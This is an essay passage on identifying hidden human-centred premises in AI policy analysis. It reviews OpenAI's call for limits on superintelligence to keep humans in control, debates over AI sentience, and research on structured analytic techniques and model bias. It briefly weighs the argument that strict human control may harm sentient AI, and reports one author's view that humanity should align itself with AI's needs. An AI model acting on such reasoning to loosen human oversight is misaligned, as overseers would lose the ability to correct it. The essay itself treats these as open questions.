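The biggest change from removing the premise about steering is that *not* building AGI becomes an option. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first and to start helping it, but somebody still builds AGI. OpenAI took a different position on superintelligence in November 2026. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman, Brockman and the company call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes them as saying that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over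 its future.

This turns human control from an assumption of the mission into a condition for going ahead. Alignment alone might not meet that condition. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes the post's warning that, even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the post, Downes (2026) reads it as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That goes a little far, because OpenAI also wants developers to prove that they have enough safeguards before they pass each threshold, which would be a real limit if enforced. But, as Constantin points out, the post doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The analyst should therefore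 list such limits as an option that governments could develop, not as a protection that already exists.

The proposal also makes the choice of comparison class more important. A limit on how smart AI becomes relative to people seems to need a scale that measures both, and Pachocki doubts that the two are directly comparable. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, but Pachocki accepts that the score is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's test for the first threshold, whether people can still monitor what a model does, looks more practical because it doesn't require a common scale of intelligence.

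Giving everyone on Earth a personal AGI would serve the mission well if only human interests counted. An analyst who denies that premise has to consider that the systems might be sentient, in which case the policy could create billions of beings whose whole purpose was to serve somebody else. That might be acceptable if they enjoyed the work but terrible if they didn't, so the analyst would want evidence about their welfare before recommending the policy.

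Conitzer, in *Ant Aligned Humans*, imagines humans whose goals are aligned with those of ants. In one version, the humans never develop science or, presumably, much else that people value. Conitzer leaves open whether a superintelligent AI's freedom would likewise be valuable in itself. Degroot (2026), in *Alignment Cuts Both Ways*, argues more firmly that humanity should align itself with AI's needs, as well as aligning AI with humanity's. Degroot's proposal is premature if it means giving up human interests for those of machines that may feel nothing. It is easier to accept as a reason to find out whether the machines have needs.

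The two denials lead to conflicting conclusions about how strictly people should control AI. Strict control seems more urgent to someone who fears losing the ability to steer AI, but it may harm AI systems if they are sentient. Delaying AGI avoids part of this conflict, because people don't have to restrain a mind they haven't built. But delay also has drawbacks for people alive now, as Barnett argued.

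### A premise kept on purpose

The analyst keeps the openly anthropocentric premise that being human is enough to have a claim to the benefits. Pachocki similarly wants to "enshrine an intrinsic value to being human" in a world where AI could do most tasks.

Singer would object that sentience, not species, gives someone a claim. Nearly every living person passes both tests, but the analyst has a practical reason to prefer the species test, since a government can apply it without judging anybody's mind. An official who had to decide which humans were sentient enough could abuse that power, and a test based on usefulness or intelligence would exclude people just when machines overtook them. The premise doesn't rule out claims by animals or machines, so an impartial reader can accept it as a minimum.

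The analyst could put the following statement at the head of the report:

> **Premises.** We compare AI with people because employers do, and by AGI we mean highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most of the paid work done in 2018. We do not use human level to judge danger, or economic growth to judge benefit. We expect somebody to build AGI. We do not assume that people will be able to steer it, and we mark every recommendation that would fail if they could not. We will review this analysis if developers can no longer monitor what their most capable systems do. Because people's interests conflict, we name the groups that would gain or lose from each option. Some benefits, such as cures, can reach everyone, but an advantage over other people cannot. We disagree about how much the interests of animals count, and we do not know whether AI systems will have any interests. We report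 effects on both separately from effects on people, and say where counting them would change our advice. We deliberately keep the premise that every human being has a claim to share in the benefits of AGI, whether or not anyone needs their work. This is a value we cannot prove. We keep it because a test of usefulness or intelligence would exclude people just as machines overtook them, and because we trust no official to decide which humans count. It does not mean that only humans have claims.

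## Do these procedures improve judgement?

Nobody seems to have tested these procedures on human-centred assumptions about AI. The evidence comes from business planning and intelligence analysis, and much of it concerns similar procedures, not these exact ones. It suggests that organised disagreement helps groups find and question assumptions, but there is much weaker evidence that people then judge the facts more accurately.

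Noticing an assumption is a different benefit from estimating its probability more accurately. Suppose the labour ministry's officials notice for the first time that their plan depends on people continuing to earn wages. This is useful to know even if they are no better at estimating how likely it is. But if they put the probability at 95% when the evidence supports only 60%, they may still choose the wrong plan.

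### Experiments on organised disagreement

Much of the business research compares three ways for a group to reach a decision. In dialectical inquiry, some members present a plan with its assumptions, others deny those assumptions and build a rival plan, and the two sides then debate. Mason proposed this method in 1969, and strategic assumption surfacing builds on it. In devil's advocacy, critics attack the plan but offer no rival. In a consensus group, everyone talks freely until they can all accept a decision.

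Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy and consensus in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision-Making* (1986). Groups of MBA students analysed a business case, and management teachers and researchers rated their recommendations and assumptions. The dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy groups were both rated above the consensus groups, and the assumptions from dialectical inquiry were rated above those from devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to keep working together and to accept their group's decision.

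*Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) repeated the comparison with middle managers over a longer period. The conflict groups again made better decisions than the consensus groups, and their members reported rethinking their own assumptions more, but they accepted their group's decisions less. In *Group strategic decision making*, however, Fjermestad, Czech and colleagues had group members work online at different times, and dialectical inquiry led to decisions no more effective than those of groups seeking a constructive consensus.

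Researchers disagree about whether dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy works better. The 1989 experiment found no difference between them. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro studied 25 groups in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* and found that devil's advocacy produced better assumptions, the opposite of the 1986 result, though those groups took longer to write their plans. Charles Schwenk's 1989 analysis of pooled results from earlier experiments found neither method superior. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarise his 1990 pooled analysis as showing that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who did not.

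*Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) counted 52 studies in the fifty years after Mason's proposal. Case and field studies in organisations support dialectical inquiry, while experiments favour devil's advocacy. One reason may be that some experiments tested very little of Mason's method. In a 1980 experiment by Cosier and Schwenk, for example, 96 business students predicted a company's price/earnings ratio from three financial figures, after receiving a plan alone, a plan with a counterplan, or a plan with a critique. Defenders of dialectical inquiry objected that reading two documents is not a debate. In the field studies, companies tried a method on their own strategy, but there is seldom an identical company to compare the results with.

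Cosier and Schwenk suggested that a critique leads people back to the evidence, whereas presenting a plan and a counterplan leads them to choose between two sets of assumptions. That would matter for human-centred premises, because both plans may share them. If the ministry's draft relies on retraining and the rival plan relies on shorter working hours, both assume that people will still have jobs, and the two sides could debate at length without mentioning it. A critic with no plan to defend might be more likely to notice.

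### Do people mind the arguments?

A ministry has to carry out its plan, so it matters whether the planners accept it. The two experiments by Schweiger and his co-authors suggest that conflict makes acceptance harder. Chanin and Simko (1991) found the reverse in *The Boundaries Extended*. They used the same design with 16 groups of four students and eight groups of four managers, but replaced the written case with a computerised business game. Participants were more satisfied with both kinds of conflict than with consensus and, according to Chanin and Simko, found the debates in dialectical inquiry exhilarating.

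Only four student groups and two groups of managers used each method, so one lively group could have changed the averages a lot. The game may also have been more fun than the case. But as the managers in the 1989 experiment gained experience, they reacted better to all the methods and needed less time, so a ministry that dislikes its first debate has some reason to try another.

Chanin and Simko also criticise the 1986 experiment for relying on judges' opinions. They measured spending instead, and found that dialectical inquiry led groups to budget more for factories and for research and development. They took this as a sign of long-term thinking, but bigger budgets do not show that the groups chose well, since a company can invest too much. The judges in 1986 at least assessed the quality of the plans, though nobody carried the plans out to see whether they worked.

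### What intelligence agencies have learned

Since the failures over Iraq, American intelligence agencies have trained analysts in "structured analytic techniques", including the key assumptions check. Stephen Coulthart's dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, evaluated 12 of these techniques using a random sample from more than 2,000 studies. Coulthart found moderate to strong evidence for three: brainstorming, devil's advocacy and the analysis of competing hypotheses. The key assumptions check was not one of the three. Coulthart also surveyed 80 analysts at one agency, and a third said they never used the techniques. Analysts with training were more likely to use them, but time pressure made no clear difference.

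The RAND assessment by Artner, Girven and Bruce gives some indirect support for checking assumptions. They read 63 intelligence publications from 2013 and 2014 and found that 18 explicitly used the techniques. Those 18 generally considered a wider range of outcomes. The others often described one expected future in which present trends continued, without questioning the assumptions behind it.

In one CIA assessment in the sample, analysts used the check to identify four assumptions beneath a widely shared judgement. For each assumption, they set out the evidence for and against it, the gaps in the information, what would follow if it were wrong, and whether it might once have been true but no longer was. They also recorded colleagues' dissent. Artner and his co-authors thought this helped the analysts discuss several plausible outcomes, but would suit specialists better than a senior official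 who wanted a single prediction.

RAND's reviewers did not check whether any of the forecasts came true. They also knew which publications used the techniques, and analysts who chose to use them may already have been more open-minded. The sample was small, and the reviewers did not mean their conclusions to apply to intelligence work in general. So the review supports the claim that the techniques are associated with broader analysis, but not that they make analysis more accurate.

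### A test of accuracy

Researchers have tested the analysis of competing hypotheses more than any other of these techniques. An analyst draws a table with the possible explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, and rates how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation. The analyst then adds up only the ratings that show a conflict, and prefers the explanation with the fewest points against it. This can give odd results, because an explanation that strongly fits four pieces of evidence and strongly conflicts with a fifth loses to one that weakly fits one piece, mildly conflicts with another and has nothing to do with the rest.

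In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) randomly divided 50 British intelligence analysts into two groups. One group had just been trained in the technique and had to use it, while the other could use any approach. Both read about a detainee from an imaginary region with four tribes, which made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of its people. They also learned which of 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, the detainee had, and how common each characteristic was in each tribe. They then estimated the probability that the detainee belonged to each tribe.

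The trained group was much better at recognising which characteristics were informative. Their ratings of usefulness correlated 0.68 on average with a mathematical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 for the untrained group. But their probability estimates were no more accurate. They missed the correct figures by an average of 26 percentage points, against 21 for the untrained group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Random guesses would have missed by 33. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports that, among the same analysts, those using the technique were less likely to take account of the tribes' sizes.

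The analysts also gave the four tribes probabilities that should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 177% in the trained group and 154% in the other. Mandel and colleagues corrected this by finding the closest set of figures that added up to 100%. For example, if officials gave three mutually exclusive futures probabilities of 60%, 35% and 20%, this method would take 5 points from each to get 55%, 30% and 15%. The correction reduced the analysts' average error by 35%. Averaging all 50 analysts' corrected figures brought the total reduction to 61%, though much of the benefit of averaging appeared with groups of only two or three.

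Arithmetic of this kind may help the ministry's forecasts more than another workshop would, but it cannot reveal a scenario that everyone has overlooked. If nobody lists a gradual loss of control, the probabilities of the other scenarios will still add up to 100%.

Mandel and colleagues reject Coulthart's favourable verdict on the technique because the earlier studies were small, often lacked proper comparison groups and almost never measured accuracy. Their view seems better supported, since six experiments on the technique, taken together, show little or no overall benefit to the quality of judgement, and possibly some harm. Their own experiment also has limits. The task was artificial, and the correct answers depended on treating the 12 characteristics as independent. The experiment also gave the analysts all four possibilities at the start, so it did not test whether any technique would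 help them think of a fifth.

The result therefore doesn't count directly against the key assumptions check or Ulrich's boundary questions, which are mainly ways to notice what is missing. It does show that a procedure can improve one step of an analysis without improving the answer.

### What imagining the future adds

A well-known statistic seems to support the procedure of looking back from an imagined future. The psychologist Gary Klein developed the "premortem", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and explains why. In a 2007 article, he wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes, and he attributed this finding to an experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington.

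In *Back to the Future* (1989), Mitchell and her colleagues asked people to explain events, and varied whether the event lay in the past or the future and whether it was certain or only possible. Placing it in the past made little difference by itself. People gave longer explanations of events they took as certain, with more reasons that described specific happenings. The study did not measure whether the reasons were correct, so it does not show that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for it. The 30% figure can at best describe how much explanation people produced.

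The ministry can still use this. When the officials imagine 2060, they should treat it as settled, not just possible, that the government no longer needs workers, taxpayers or soldiers. They will probably think of more reasons why this came about, though not necessarily good ones.

RAND's reviewers note that working through scenarios made people's predictions worse in two experiments that Philip Tetlock reported in 2005. This is probably because vivid stories make many futures seem probable at once, as one would expect from the fault-tree research. Supporters of scenarios reply that they are meant to prepare policymakers for several futures, not to predict which will occur. That is a fair answer as long as nobody later reads the scenarios as forecasts. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) argues for bringing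 structured techniques and forecasting closer together. For the ministry, this could mean using the procedures to choose questions, then making forecasts on those questions that can be scored later.

### Can AI models find hidden premises?

A language model can list dozens of possible premises in seconds and argue for positions that nobody at the ministry holds. *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025) tested how well 11 models could write questions that expose the assumptions behind an argument. The test was built on about 5,000 hand-labelled questions, and the task proved difficult for the models. Today's models are stronger, but the test did not concern premises about humans, where a model may have the same blind spots as the people whose writing it learned from. For example, neither the models that drafted Sarma and colleagues' review of AGI forecasting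 nor its human authors noticed a misreading of a survey question.

Grasso and Locci, in *A Multilingual Investigation of Anthropocentrism in GPT-4o*, looked for human-centred language in what OpenAI's GPT-4o writes about nature. They gave it 50 prompts each in English, Italian and German, such as "What are animals for?" and "Provide a description of soil." Some prompts asked for a human-centred viewpoint, some for a nature-centred one and some for neither. They then compiled a list of 424 human-centred terms, such as "meat", "leather" and "tourism", and calculated what share of the words in the answers, excluding very common ones, were on the list.

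| Language | No viewpoint requested | Human-centred viewpoint | Nature-centred viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 37% | 45% | 30% |
| Italian | 25% | 43% | 27% |
| German | 21% | 35% | 14% |

The Italian answers described trees as resources for timber, fuel and building, and flowers as edible and useful for making honey and essential oils. Asking for a nature-centred viewpoint reduced the share of listed terms by a third in German and by a fifth in English, but not at all in Italian. Grasso and Locci report 13% for the nature-centred Italian answers, but their counts show that 3,282 of the 12,319 words, or 27%, matched the list. An analyst who tells a model to "think like an ecosystem" may therefore get less change than expected.

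The figures probably overstate the bias. The question "What are animals for?" implies that animals are for something, so an answer about meat and companionship partly reflects the wording. Grasso and Locci also took the terms they counted from answers to human-centred prompts, and counted each term regardless of how it was used, so "cows do not exist to give us milk" could add to the score. The nature-centred prompts differed between languages, since the German version asked for an "ecological" viewpoint, which is not quite the same as a nature-centred one. GPT-4o is also well behind the models of late 2026. The study is good evidence that GPT-4o readily mentioned human uses of nature, but weaker evidence of how strong the bias was or which language showed it most.

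*Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) tested models more directly for prejudice against animals. The models reliably recognised speciesist statements but rarely condemned them. Recognition is the more useful ability for an analyst looking for hidden premises. A model that condemned every such statement would take a side in the dispute between Singer and Williams instead of only pointing out where it arises.

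In the same study, the models chose to save one human over several animals more often than people did. But they also tended to favour the being with the greater mental capacities, even when it was an animal. In Caviola's earlier study, most people chose a human over a chimpanzee with a more advanced mind. So a model that appears to correct a human premise can introduce one of its own, that intelligence determines how much a being matters.

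The ministry's officials should write their own list before they look at the model's, because people who see a list tend to underestimate what is missing from it. They could then ask the model for separate lists from the standpoints of someone who puts humans first, someone who rejects this, and a critic who thinks both have misjudged the facts. A person should test each suggested premise by assuming it is false and checking whether the argument still holds, because the model can quickly list many premises that the plan may not depend on.

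### How the procedures go wrong

Officials can treat a list of assumptions as a formality. RAND's reviewers warn that the techniques are unlikely to help if they become "box-checking exercises". They also found that many publications from the National Intelligence Council, which advises the head of US intelligence, opened with key assumptions but never offered an alternative. A ministry could likewise write "We assume that people will keep control of AI" at the start of a report and never consider what happens if they don't. To prevent this, officials should write beside each premise what they would do differently if it were false. They should drop the premise if they would do nothing differently, and include the alternative in the report if they would do a great deal differently.

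People can also use the procedures against their opponents. A supporter of rapid AI development might write that those who want delay "assume that only humans matter", and a supporter of delay might reply that the others "assume that machines have feelings". Many people on each side would reject the premise attributed to them, and their arguments may not need it. Chanin and Simko propose a change to dialectical inquiry, called dialectical exchange, that could help. Each side develops its own assumptions and plan, then argues for the other side's. They had not tested this method when they proposed it. The ministry could add a rule that no premise is listed under someone's name until that person agrees that it fairly states what their argument needs.

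Role-playing also has limits. RAND's reviewers cite research in which an appointed devil's advocate did not make people re-examine their assumptions, and sometimes made them more confident in their existing beliefs. Participants may feel that they have dealt with an objection because a colleague read it out. De Dreu and Weingart cite a 2002 study by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in which teams made better decisions when their members really disagreed before the discussion. Inviting someone who thinks the ministry is wrong is therefore better than asking an official to play that role.

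Some teams have the opposite problem and never stop questioning premises. Every premise depends on others, so a determined sceptic can ask why wages matter, then why income matters, then why anyone's welfare matters, while the government still has to decide whether to train more nurses. Many of the analysts RAND interviewed thought the techniques took too long for urgent work. The ministry can set a time limit and stop earlier if, say, denying the last five premises left the plan unchanged. It can act on a premise it has not proved, provided it names a signpost that would make it reconsider. The premise may still be false, but more argument is unlikely to be worth the delay.

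The last danger is a new bias against humans. In 2016, Welton Chang and Tetlock warned that techniques for correcting one bias could push analysts into the opposite one. Someone who has spent a week looking for human-centred assumptions may start to treat "human-centred" as meaning "wrong". Suppose an official proposes letting anyone who loses a benefit because of an AI system's decision appeal to a person, and a colleague objects that this is anthropocentric. Even if it is, the appeal could catch errors, and claimants may reasonably want to explain themselves to somebody who can be held responsible.

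The remedy is to examine opposite assumptions too. A team that lists "People will keep control" should also list "People cannot stop the companies", and ask for evidence of each. If it questions the belief that machines can never be conscious, it should also question the belief that intelligent machines must be. If someone rejects a conclusion because it favours humans, the others can ask whether that person would accept the same argument if it favoured an AI.
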